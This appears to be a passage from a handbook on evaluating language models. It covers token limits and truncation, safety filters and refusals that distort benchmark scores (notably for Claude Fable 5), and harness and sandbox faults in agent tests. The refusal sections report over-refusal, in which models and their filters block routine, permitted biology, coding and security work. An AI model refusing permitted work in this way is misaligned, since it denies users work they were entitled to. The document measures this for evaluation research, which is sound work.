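Some experiments change the limit and nothing else. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave Qwen3-8B the 1,319 questions of the GSM8K mathematics test under seven limits, with the same prompts and scoring rule each time:

| Limit, in tokens | Accuracy | Replies that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100.0% |
| 16 | 1.36% | 100.0% |
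| 64 | 2.27% | 100.0% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

A truncated reply can still earn credit. With a 256-token limit, only 40.8% of replies finished, but accuracy was 51.55%, so at least a tenth of all replies were cut off and still marked correct. The extractor may have found the right number in unfinished working, or the model may have given its answer and kept writing.

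Qwen3-8B can also answer with a separate reasoning mode switched on, and then it needs far more room. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, compared the two modes on the same test. At 256 tokens the model scored 87.5% when it answered directly and 18.0% in reasoning mode, where 98.6% of its replies hit the limit. At 512 tokens the scores were 93.1% and 56.9%. Nie and colleagues break the reasoning score down as follows:

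accuracy = F × a + (1 − F) × t

F is the share of replies that finish within the limit, a is the accuracy on those, and t is the accuracy on the truncated ones. At 512 tokens this gives

0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%

The truncated replies earn some credit because the extractor falls back on the last number in the text. This rule favours the reasoning mode, which still scored 36 points lower.

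The 99.0% probably overstates how well the model would do without a token limit, because the unfinished answers are not a random sample of all its answers. The reasoning mode caught up with direct answering only at 2,048 tokens, and direct answering had levelled off by then at around 93%.

Qwen3.5-27B, a newer and larger model, did worse under the same limit. It scored 18.4% in reasoning mode at 512 tokens because only 0.7% of its replies finished. When it answered directly, it scored 95.5%, slightly better than Qwen3-8B. Nie and colleagues attribute the longer reasoning to the model's size, but the models also belong to different generations, so size may not be the whole explanation.

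### Rankings under one limit

Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, ran four models on three tests under seven limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens. On GSM8K at 256 tokens, Llama-3.3-70B led GPT-OSS-20B by 62.4% to 48.6%. At 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS scored about 95% and Llama scored 77.6%.

Even 4,096 tokens was too few for some models. Qwen3-32B reached that limit before finishing on 59.7% of the GPQA-Diamond science questions, compared with 0.5% for Llama. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, GPT-OSS ranked first over all questions at the same limit, with about 71%. Qwen3-32B ranked first, with 86.7%, on the problems that all four models finished. The first ranking depends partly on how often a model finishes. The second excludes any problem that at least one of the four models didn't finish.

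A low token limit could easily reverse the ranking of two models. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, Chen (2026) allowed 65,536 tokens per reply on MATH-500. Nvidia's Nemotron Super 49B, a reasoning model, was right 96.1% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B 76.2%. Nemotron's median reply was 2,249 tokens long. Llama's was 463, and 99% of its replies were no longer than 2,039. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, more than half of Nemotron's replies would have been cut off, and Chen's scorer gives such replies zero. Nemotron would have scored below 50%, while Llama would have lost about one point at most.

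Setting the same token limit for every model doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), where language models took a graduate economics exam, Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent sometimes returned more than 20,000 tokens and still finished, because its reasoning didn't count towards the limit. Models whose reasoning did count had less room.

Truncation can also make a model look better if researchers count wrong answers instead of right ones. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) used a trick question about getting to a car wash, where recommending walking is wrong because the car has to get there too. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the model in reasoning mode committed to the wrong answer in 45% to 95% of replies, depending on the condition, and reasoning seemed to reduce the error. But 35 replies contained no answer, and 31 of those had run out of tokens during the reasoning.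 The researchers generated all 210 reasoning replies again with a limit of 4,096 tokens. None hit the limit, the error rates rose to between 85% and 100%, and the apparent benefit of reasoning disappeared.

### A limit that belongs in the test

Some tests have good reason to limit how many tokens a model can use. Someone who needs an answer on a phone within seconds cares what a model can do in a few hundred tokens, and so does a company that pays for each token. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) found that Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 78.92% on simple mathematics with about 379 tokens per reply, while its reasoning version scored 72.23% with about 6,066. For these users, the extra length is a defect. Guedes de Souza and Panisson treat ability within a token budget and ability given enough tokens as two legitimate things to measure.

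A test of ability within a token budget should give the model a chance to answer. Cutting a reply off at a fixed point mostly measures whether the model's usual reply fits. *Settle* (2026) instead reports "forced accuracy", where the model must answer when it reaches the limit. With about 16,000 tokens, Qwen3-4B scored 93.89% without forcing and 95.23% with it. With 4,096 tokens, its forced accuracy was 87.70%, which gives a usable estimate of how much accuracy the model loses with the smaller budget.

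A test with a token limit left over from an old script measures neither kind of ability. *What Broke & Why* (2026), another handbook by Verma, describes how testers often copy the limit from a setup for models without reasoning, where it was ample. In one experiment in *When are likely answers right?* (2026), the researchers switched on reasoning for the Qwen3 models but kept the previous limit, which they had set to fit their computing resources. Scores often fell on three of six datasets. They attributed this mainly to replies that ran out of tokens, and based their main analysis on the models without reasoning.

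A low token limit saves less money than it seems to. *Wrong and More Confident* points out that providers charge for the tokens a model generates, so a 700-token reply costs the same under any limit that lets it finish. A limit does save money on the occasional reply that would otherwise be very long. In Chen's experiment, the last 11 of Llama's 15,000 requests took up 53.9% of the running time.

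### Models that never stop

Some of these endless replies would fail under any limit. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) gave seven fairly small reasoning models programming tasks with a generous limit of 32,000 tokens. For several combinations of model and benchmark, more than half of the replies used all 32,000 tokens while still reasoning. Of all the replies that ended this way, 94% contained a loop, which the paper defines as a passage of at least 2,000 characters that repeats a pattern at least three times.

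A model stuck in a loop would probably keep repeating itself if the limit were higher, so its zero is a fair measurement of the model under those settings, though not necessarily under others. Twist and colleagues always had the model choose its most probable next token, which tends to encourage repetition. Chen used the randomness settings that the models' makers recommend, and only 31 of 45,000 replies reached the limit, 25 of them with exactly repeating endings. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Chen's limit was twice as high and the tasks were different.

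Raising the token limit is a good way to tell an unfinished solution from a loop. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) compared limits of 20,000 and 100,000 tokens for Qwen3.6-35B. In the main experiment, the share of unusable replies fell substantially with the higher limit and overall accuracy rose, while accuracy on the usable replies stayed about the same. This suggests that the lower limit had cut the model off before it gave answers it was able to give.

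No single output limit suits every test. *DiffAdapt* (2025) ran Qwen3-4B with a high limit and found that its longest replies were about 1,500 tokens on GSM8K but 18,000 on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition. Verma recommends testing limits on a separate sample of questions and raising them until almost every reply finishes and the score levels off.

### What the log shows

Most services return a finish reason with each reply. "Length" means that the reply reached the limit. "Stop" usually means that the model finished by itself, but in OpenAI's widely copied format it also covers a stop sequence, so Qwen3.6's empty replies on RedSage-Bench could have carried the same label as complete ones. The finish reason therefore has to be read together with the token count and the final answer:

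| What happened | Finish reason | Tokens generated | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model finished | stop | below the limit | present |
| The limit cut off the reasoning | length | equal to the limit | empty, or a number from the working |
| A stop sequence fired in the reasoning | often stop | unusually few | empty |
| The model got into a loop | length | equal to the limit | usually empty, with repeating text before it |
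| The service rejected the request | none | none | empty, or an error message |

Checking only for empty answers would have missed the SecEval failure, because the answer field contained an error message. It can also miss truncated reasoning if the extractor accepts any number it finds as the answer.

Counting reasoning and answer tokens separately helps show whether the output stopped before the answer. When Verma ran Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode with a 256-token limit, its replies averaged 256 reasoning tokens and no answer tokens. The model still scored 8.4%, which would look like very poor mathematical ability without the token counts.

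How a tester fixes cut-off output affects what the new score means. In *Same question, different history* (2026), a study of how models describe disputed history, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 gave a complete answer in only about 23% of cases. When the researchers switched off its reasoning, the figure rose to about 95%. The answers were now usable, but they came from GLM-5.1 without its default reasoning. A higher output limit, if the researchers could have afforded one, would have let them test the model with its reasoning on.

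The same fields are worth logging for a judge. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) used a panel of model judgments to decide whether mathematical reasoning was sound, and a solution needed a majority of approvals. A judgment that ran out of tokens could not count as an approval, so a solution could fail without a single rejection. The researchers also recalculated the scores with every unfinished judgment counted as an approval. The difference between the two scores is the most that the judge's token limit could have lowered the model's score.

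## What does a capability score mean when the model refuses the questions?

An empty reply can also come from a refusal. AI companies don't want their products to help anyone build a weapon or break into a computer, so they train models to decline some requests and add filters that block others. Test questions about biology, chemistry and computer security often resemble those requests. If the harness grades a refusal like any other answer, the score falls for a reason that has little to do with what the model knows.

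### Who declines, and when

A model can refuse in words, such as "I can't help with that." The service hosting the model gives this reply the same finish reason as a correct answer, so someone has to read the text, or run a program that does, to detect the refusal.

A filter is a separate program, usually a smaller AI model trained to recognise certain subjects. It checks what users send to the main model and what the main model writes. If it blocks the prompt, the main model never receives the question and generates no tokens.

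A filter can also interrupt a reply partway through, or stop an agent that has already opened files and run commands, leaving the harness with only a fragment. Anthropic tells developers in *Refusals and fallback* to discard any partial output. Otherwise an extractor could take an answer from it, as it can from a truncated reply.

*Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, by the biology software company LatchBio, measures how often a model declines a task and how often the provider's filter blocks it. The test has 61 routine research tasks adapted from published work and 46 invented tasks that conceal a biological hazard. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had to carry out the routine tasks, the filter blocked 40% of them and the model declined 4%. Filters also caused more refusals than models in most of the 16 combinations of model and harness.

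Much of the refusal seems to depend on vocabulary. The routine tasks are full of words such as "pathogen", and nearly every combination refused them more often than the concealed hazards. Combinations that refused more of the routine tasks also tended to refuse more of the hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. LatchBio concludes that the surface wording of the task triggers both kinds of refusal. Such a refusal gives very little information about how well the model understands the biology.

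### What the harness receives

When a filter blocks a request to one of Anthropic's newer models, Anthropic returns status code 200, the HTTP code for success. The content is empty, and the stop reason (Anthropic's name for the finish reason) is "refusal". Another field usually names the subject area, such as "cyber" or "bio".

One category of blocked request can affect a test on any subject. Anthropic blocks requests that ask a model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its reply. Common triggers include a scratchpad to fill in before the answer or a "reasoning" field in JSON, which testers often include in their prompts. Anthropic doesn't suggest another model for these requests, so the tester has to change the prompt.

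These refusals return status code 200, so software that monitors for errors doesn't detect them. If the tester sends the questions as a batch, each refused item is marked "succeeded". The labels also differ between programs. The agent toolkit Strands Agents has separate stop reasons for filtered content, guardrail interventions and refusals, so a harness that checks for only one can miss the others.

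Inspect, the harness of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), records the signal as "content_filter". But UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, part of the harness documentation, explains that the attempt is still scored by default and typically gets a zero that is "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". The stop reason remains in the log, but someone who looks only at the scores won't see it.

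Testers can make Inspect treat each refusal as an error instead, but they then need a second setting to keep the first refusal from stopping the whole evaluation. Some scaffolds still hide the refusal, because they catch every error around a request and carry on. Judges can decline requests too, so *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) records a judge's refusals separately from its unreadable verdicts.

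Epoch AI could retry requests that had failed because a host was busy, but retrying a refused request rarely helps. Anthropic warns that the same model will usually refuse it again, and offers a fallback that sends the blocked request to another, usually weaker, model. The response includes the name of the model that answered.

A fallback produces an answer but makes the record harder to interpret. After one blocked request, Anthropic may send the rest of the conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those later turns contain no refusal because the first model never received them, so counting refusals understates how many turns the fallback model answered. If the fallback model is overloaded, the original refusal stands, so sending too many requests at once may produce more refusals than sending them slowly. UK AISI adds that the fallback setting works only on Anthropic's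 own service. Inspect ignores the setting and gives a warning when the tester reaches the same model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two versions with identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of approved partners, while the public got Claude Fable 5, which had extra filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI models, and distillation (training another model on Claude's output). Anthropic said in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests but triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi collected complaints about harmless requests that the filters had stopped, including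 a pure mathematics question and a paper on the ethics of spreading life through space, the latter apparently because it mentioned bacterial spores.

The handling of a blocked request depended on how the user reached the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the two versions, the consumer apps sent the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user. The API, the interface through which other programs use the model, returned a refusal unless the developer had turned on the fallback. Some other Claude interfaces always switched to Opus and recorded a separate event. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that evaluators who used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, therefore had to search the event logs to find out which model had done each task.

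For the first two days, one safeguard reduced Claude's capabilities during a conversation when it detected work on frontier AI models, without blocking anything. An evaluator in that field would have had even less warning, because the deliberately weakened model still gave complete answers and no stop reason indicated the change. thezvi describes these changes as silent. After objections, Anthropic withdrew them, and by 11 June it had replaced the safeguard with a filter that triggers a visible fallback.

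Evaluators handled refusals in different ways. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, tested Fable 5 before its release with Opus 4.8 as the fallback and published scores that combine both models' answers. Opus took over in about 8% of the tasks in the company's Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks. Fable 5 ranked first on the index with a combined score of 64.9.

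The share of fallbacks varied with the subject. It was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but Artificial Analysis recorded only 2% on GDPval-AA, which consists of realistic office work. Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, more than 7 points above Opus. If Opus did about as well on the 9% it took over as on the whole test, it contributed roughly 4 of the 53 points, so Fable 5 would still have led with those questions counted as failures. The blended score doesn't measure how well Fable 5 itself would have answered them.

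Vals AI, another evaluation company, used the same fallback. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) attributes this to a high rate of refusals, especially on questions about biology and cybersecurity. The company also published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure, even if Opus had then answered correctly. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* compares the two sets. Counting refusals as failures lowered the score on the Vals Index, the company's overall measure, only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On the GPQA Diamond science questions, it lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 fell from 2nd place to 94th.

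The two GPQA scores come from the same answers, so they reveal roughly how Fable 5 did on the questions it received. The difference of 37.62 points consists of questions that Opus answered correctly after a refusal. The remaining wrong answers, 6.82% of the total, could have come from either model. The share of refused questions was therefore at least 37.62% and at most 37.62% + 6.82% = 44.44%. Fable 5 answered the rest itself, and its accuracy on those questions was

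at least 55.56 / (100 − 37.62) = 89.1%, and at most 55.56 / (100 − 44.44) = 100%

The filters blocked about two fifths of the test, and Fable 5 gave very few wrong answers to the rest. A reader who saw only its score of 55.56% would mistake it for a mediocre science model.

The Vals Index hardly changed because successful fallbacks accounted for only 0.22 points of it. Most of the index apparently consists of work that rarely triggers the filters. A buyer who looked only at the index would not have learned that Fable 5 was almost unusable for biology through the API without a fallback.

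*Agents' Last Exam*, a test of long tasks for agents, raised a harder problem, because the switch to Opus could happen in the middle of a task. Its evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. They separated "untouched" tasks, which Fable 5 had done alone, from composite ones to which Opus had contributed some or all of the work. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the untouched tasks, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus. Where the filters had brought in Opus, the pass rate was 17.6%. Over everything, Fable 5 with its fallback passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%. (With 35% of tasks in the composite group, the average should be about 21%, so the evaluators may have counted the tasks differently for the two figures.)

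Separating the tasks in this way shows what Fable 5 could do without help. Comparing all models on the same untouched tasks avoids giving Fable 5 an easier test than the other models. GPT-5.5 scored almost the same on the untouched tasks as on the full set, which suggests that the two were about equally hard for it. But the comparison still covers only the subjects that the filters allowed.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, published no verified score because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days. The foundation didn't want to hand over its secret questions. Readers could at least see that this result was missing.

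### The same weights with and without filters

Anthropic didn't release Mythos 5 to the public, so companies such as Vals AI couldn't run their benchmarks on it. Anthropic could, and a comparison of the two versions comes close to measuring the effect of the filters alone. The System Card gives both scores for four benchmarks, along with those of Opus 4.8:

| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | Fable 5, with fallback | Opus 4.8 |
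|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 95.5 | 95.0 | 88.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder repairs) | 80.3 | 80.0 | 69.2 |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |

The first three pairs are practically equal. On Terminal-Bench, the filters handed 20.9% of the attempts to Opus, and Fable 5 lost most of its lead over the older model. Simple arithmetic predicts a smaller loss. If f is the share of attempts handed over, M the score without filters and O the fallback model's score, and if the attempts handed over are typical of the whole test, then

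blended score = (1 − f) × M + f × O

which gives 0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 = 86.9. The actual score was 84.3. Chance may explain some of the difference, since the test has only 89 different tasks. The filters may also have picked out harder tasks. A third possibility is that the handover itself does damage. Opus can't read the reasoning that Fable 5 has stored, so according to Anthropic the system drops it, and Opus has to continue a half-finished job without knowing all the reasons for the earlier steps.

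Subtracting O from both sides of the formula gives (1 − f) × (M − O), so under the same assumption a blended score shrinks the new model's lead in proportion to the share of tasks that model hands over. If the filters block everything, the lead disappears. Fable 5's filters blocked the ProgramBench tasks, as thezvi notes, so a "Fable 5" score with fallback would have been another Opus score. On that benchmark, Mythos 5 scored between 84% and 93% and Opus between 79% and 88%.

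### The July fall

Three days after the launch, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 because someone had found a way around its filters. The model returned in July, and many users thought it had become worse. Its score on BridgeBench, another benchmark, had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9.

In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) says that the weights had not changed and that a filter was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, by Mercor, a company that tests models on professional work, supports this explanation with results from two other benchmarks. Mercor reports that Anthropic had added a cybersecurity filter, which flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often and sent them to Opus.

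On APEX-SWE, Mercor's software engineering benchmark, Fable 5 scored 54.8%, about 10 points less than in June. Nearly all of the loss came from the half of the test that involves diagnosing faults from the records of running software, where its score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. On the other half, which involves connecting different systems, it fell only from 61.33% to 59.33%. On APEX-Agents, which tests office and professional tasks, it scored 43.3%, compared with 43.6% in June. A general decline in the model would probably have shown up in all three scores, so a filter that reacts to debugging explains the pattern much better.

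When a model hands all its blocked tasks to a fallback model, its score should normally land between its own level and the fallback's. On APEX-SWE, for instance, Opus scored 45.3%, so Fable 5 still came first. The fall to 25.9 on BridgeBench is large enough to suggest either that Opus failed most of the tasks it received or that some blocked tasks got no credit. We can't tell which from the score alone, but neither would mean that Fable 5 had lost ability.

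### Changes to the filters and the arrival of Fable 5.1

On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a more precise biology filter. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked so that people could use the model for other work while it improved the filter. The update reduced biology-related fallbacks, in which another model answers a blocked request, by about 85% across Anthropic's products. Users could now get help with laboratory results, symptoms and schoolwork. The filter still blocked virology, toxicology, molecular design and other professional work that could also help someone make weapons. By then, the fallback model was Claude Opus 5, which was newer than the one used in June.

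A blended biology score from June and one from late August therefore measure different systems, though both are called Fable 5. The 85% figure also applies to Anthropic's own users, many of whom presumably ask everyday health questions, so it is a poor guide to how often the filter will block a test written for specialists.

When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, LatchBio collected 10,552 trajectories (complete attempts at a task) across its biology benchmarks. On TxBench-PP, a drug development test, the model answered only 7 of the 100 tasks. If refusals counted as failures, it could have scored at most 7%. Leaving out the refusals wouldn't give a useful score either. With five correct answers out of seven, for example, the accuracy would be 71%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from 29% to 96%.

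Whether Fable 5.1 refused a task depended largely on its subject. It almost always refused tasks about pathogens, such as how a virus escapes immunity. It also refused less obviously dangerous tasks, including some on how human genetic variants affect the response to drugs. But it never refused a task about a model organism such as the zebrafish, and it seldom refused to write data-processing code or to count genetic differences without interpreting them. Because the data are missing not at random, accuracy on the remaining tasks would mostly measure how well the model handles zebrafish, mice and data processing.

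LatchBio could also see when the refusals happened. On its biosecurity benchmarks, most came almost instantly, which suggests a filter had blocked the prompt. On its other benchmarks, most came after the model had begun its analysis. In the median case, it had already written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. In 40% of these cases, it had opened a file in a format biologists use for data on individual cells, so the data may have triggered the filter even though the question hadn't.

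Long tasks are especially likely to run into refusals. If each step independently has a 2% chance of triggering a filter, the chance of at least one block in 50 steps is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Real steps are not independent, but the calculation helps explain why LatchBio saw refusals on 100% of its longest tasks. A test that counts refusals as failures will make the model look particularly bad at sustained work.

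The harness also affected the result. On SpatialBench-Verified, a test about analysing where genes are active in tissue, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. If the model were equally accurate on whatever it answered, and refusals counted as zeros, its score in Pi would be 39% lower than in Claude Code (0.507 / 0.832 = 0.61). LatchBio doesn't identify the cause, but the filters may react to the instructions each harness adds or to the way it displays files. With Opus 5, however, Claude Code produced more refusals than Pi on every benchmark outside biosecurity.

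LatchBio did find signs that Fable 5.1 was better at biology than Opus 5. One task was to count the large changes in a person's genome, which are usually defined as at least 50 DNA letters long. The software's default minimum was 20, which Fable 5.1 corrected and Opus 5 didn't. But LatchBio could not say how much better Fable 5.1 was overall, because too few tasks remained and they differed in difficulty. It recommended turning on a fallback so that users don't lose their progress halfway through a task.

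Fable 5.1 had fewer problems on a coding benchmark run by Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular tool for building websites. One task is worded like a report from hired hackers. Fable 5 failed it all three times, while Fable 5.1 fixed every fault in the report. The project suggests that Fable 5.1 is less likely to mistake a security task for a security problem. The benchmark runs each task only three times, so this is limited evidence.

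Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1 a score of 66, the highest on its index, with fallback models producing about 4% of the output tokens. That 4% isn't comparable with the 8% the company reported for Fable 5, which was a share of tasks, because the number of tokens varies from task to task. The company's page for the model, *Claude Fable 5.1*, now includes "Default Fallback" in the name of each entry, so readers can see that more than one model contributed to the score.

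Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) again gives two scores for the affected tests, one of which counts every task with a fallback as a failure. This stricter scoring lowered the overall index from 67.87% to 66.85% and the Terminal-Bench 2.1 score from 85.02% to 79.03%. The drop was far larger on SRE Bench, where about three quarters of the tasks involved a fallback. The Terminal-Bench figures imply that 16 of the 23 tasks with a fallback ended in success. Fable 5.1 may have done much of the work on some of those 16 before the switch, in which case the stricter score leaves out credit it had earned.

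Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) describes the same arrangement. The two versions share one underlying model, and Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology filters. Anthropic has expanded the programmes through which organisations in those fields can apply to use Mythos. Researchers at those organisations may therefore get much better results than they would expect from a public benchmark of Fable 5.2.

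### Is a refused task a failed task?

thezvi argues that evaluators should test Fable as Anthropic sells it. If a filter sends a question to Opus, the answer from Opus counts, because that is what a customer gets. The same reasoning supports a zero when there is no fallback. A laboratory that pays for a model and receives an empty reply has gained nothing, however much the model knows. For a developer who wanted to answer questions like those in GPQA through the API, without a fallback, Fable 5 really was a worse choice in June than dozens of weaker models. Leaving the refusals out would hide a serious defect in the product. It would also let a company improve its score by blocking the questions its model tends to get wrong.

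The case against counting a blocked question as a failure is that it provides no evidence about what the model can do. The filter is a separate program, and a prompt it blocks never reaches the model. Users concluded from the July results that the model had become less intelligent, when the main change was to a filter. Anthropic can change that filter again at any time without retraining the model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* points out that a score with the filters on can therefore go out of date quickly, while a score with the filters off describes a version that the public can't use.

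Both arguments are sound, but they are about different quantities. Delivered capability is what a particular user gets from the whole system, including its filters and any fallback, and someone choosing a product needs to know it. Underlying capability is what the model could do if the filters let the request through, which matters for studying progress in AI or testing for dangerous capabilities. Fable 5's delivered capability on GPQA Diamond is 93.18% with a fallback and 55.56% without one. Neither figure measures the model's underlying capability, although its accuracy of at least 89.1% on the questions it answered is useful evidence.

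Most people read a GPQA ranking as a ranking of scientific knowledge, and read that way, the 94th place is wrong. The error is unlikely to be random. Anthropic sets each model's filters according to what that model can do, so a more capable model may face stricter filters. If refusals count as failures, a company's strongest model can score below its older ones because its greater knowledge of the subject led to stricter filters.

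## When is a failed agent task the fault of the test environment?

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps by running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Safety filters can interrupt it, and so can other programs. Testing an agent requires a working computer as well as tasks and a scoring rule, and faults in that computer can also lead to scores of zero.

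Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents that work by typing commands, includes a task called bn-fit-modify. The agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several quantities depend on one another. An attempt goes through five steps, and each can fail without the model being at fault:

1. The service that hosts the model joins the instructions, the list of tools and the conversation so far into one text, using the layout the model learned in training. If the layout is wrong, the model may carry on the conversation without ever using a tool.
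2. The model writes a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs, such as a command to install a package. A parser converts this text into an instruction that the harness can carry out. If the parser can't read it, the command never runs.
3. The command runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The network may be down, or the package may have changed since the designers wrote the task.
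4. The sandbox has limits on memory and time. If the installation needs too much memory, the system may shut the sandbox down before the agent has started on the actual problem.
5. When the agent finishes, a program called the verifier tests the files it has left behind. The verifier may crash, or it may reject a correct solution.

### Tool calls that never run

Each family of models writes tool calls in its own layout, so a host that gets one detail wrong can lose a large share of them. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, publishes their weights, and many other companies host them. After users reported problems with tool calls, Moonshot began comparing the hosts. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends the same 4,000 requests to each host and measures two things. One is how closely the host's replies agree with those of Moonshot's own service on when to call a tool.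 The other is the share of tool calls whose inputs fit the tool's definition. These are some of the results for the model Kimi K2-0905 on 15 November 2025:

| Host or hosting software | Agreement on when to call a tool | Tool calls | Valid calls | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | reference | 1,274 | 1,274 | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 80% or more | 1,365 | 1,365 | 100% |
| vLLM | 80% or more | 1,325 | 1,007 | 76.0% |
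| Together | 80% or more | 1,266 | 911 | 72.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 544 | 84.5% |

Moonshot accepts any agreement score of 80% or more, because its own service averaged only 84% on repeated runs. The test needs both measures, as Groq's row shows. All of Groq's calls were valid, but it often called a tool when Moonshot's service didn't, or didn't call one when Moonshot's service did. Nebius produced fewer than half as many valid calls as Moonshot.

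Moonshot sells access to its own service, so it has an interest in showing that other hosts are worse. But *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, from the developers of vLLM, a free program for hosting models, describes the same kind of problem. When its author first ran Kimi K2-0905 on vLLM, the test should have produced more than 1,200 tool calls but produced only 218 valid ones. The author traced the losses to three faults.

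The most damaging fault was that the prompt lacked the marker at its end that signals the start of the model's turn. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only settings that a model's files name explicitly, and Kimi's files didn't name the one that adds this marker. The model therefore continued the conversation in plain text. The log gave the finish reason as "stop", as it would for a normal answer that needed no tool.

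The second fault affected earlier messages that contained a tool call but no text. vLLM converted the empty text into a list, and Kimi's template printed the list's brackets and labels into the prompt, which impaired the model's responses.

The third fault was in the parser. Kimi's tool calls carry an identifier such as "functions.search:2". If the conversation contained identifiers from another system, the model sometimes copied their format and wrote "search:2" instead. The parser tried to split the identifier at the full stop, found none and discarded the otherwise valid call.

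After Moonshot corrected the model's files, valid calls rose from 218 to 1,007. Another 318 calls were still invalid, some because the model called tools that had appeared earlier in the conversation but were not available for the current request. Moonshot's own service prevents this error with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model to the available tools. The service's perfect record therefore depends on both the model and the Enforcer, and an evaluator can't blame a host for every invalid call.

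Moonshot wants users to be able to tell whether a poor result comes from the model or from how it is run. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many of the odd benchmark scores users had reported for one Moonshot model came from wrong randomness settings. Moonshot also found a stark difference between its own service and another host on one public benchmark, and later found that such differences were widespread. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* (2026), a test report on the chipmaker's hosting software, counts parser and service failures separately from errors that come from the model or need further inspection.

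An agent can still complete a task after a tool call fails, because it can try again if it gets an error message. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks. On two of the benchmarks, agents almost always had at least one failed tool call, even when they solved the task. If 28% of tool calls on a host are invalid, an agent's score may therefore fall by far less than 28%. The missing marker in vLLM was harder to recover from than an ordinary error, because the model received no message to react to.

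### Anthropic's memory experiment

Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each of its 89 tasks. When Anthropic ran the benchmark on its own computer cluster, the scores didn't match the public leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks failed because of errors in the cluster. Most of these errors were unrelated to the model's ability to solve the task.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) attributes the difference to how each system enforced the recommendations. Software that runs sandboxes reserves a set amount of memory for each sandbox and shuts the sandbox down if its memory use reaches a second set amount. Anthropic had set both amounts to the recommended figure, so a momentary spike in memory use could end an attempt. The leaderboard's sandbox provider allowed short overruns.

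Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit at all. It kept the Claude model, the harness and the tasks the same. The page gives error rates for three of the settings:

| Resources allowed | Attempts with infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | baseline |
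| Three times that amount | 2.1% | about 2 points higher, within the noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Between the strict setting and the threefold one, the error rate fell by 3.7 points, but the success rate rose by only about 2 points, which could be chance (p = 0.40). Most of the attempts that no longer crashed failed anyway, so the figures don't support the conclusion that crashes had been hiding 6 points of ability. Anthropic also saw in its data that the agent had typically run out of memory while exploring an approach that wasn't leading to a solution. In the earlier notation for missing responses, b, the accuracy on the lost attempts, was low.

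Between the threefold setting and no limit, the success rate rose by almost 4 points, while the error rate fell by only 1.6. Fewer crashes could therefore explain at most 1.6 points of the gain, even if every attempt that escaped a crash had succeeded. Anthropic attributes the rest to the extra memory, which let agents use methods that don't work without it, such as installing large packages or running demanding test suites.

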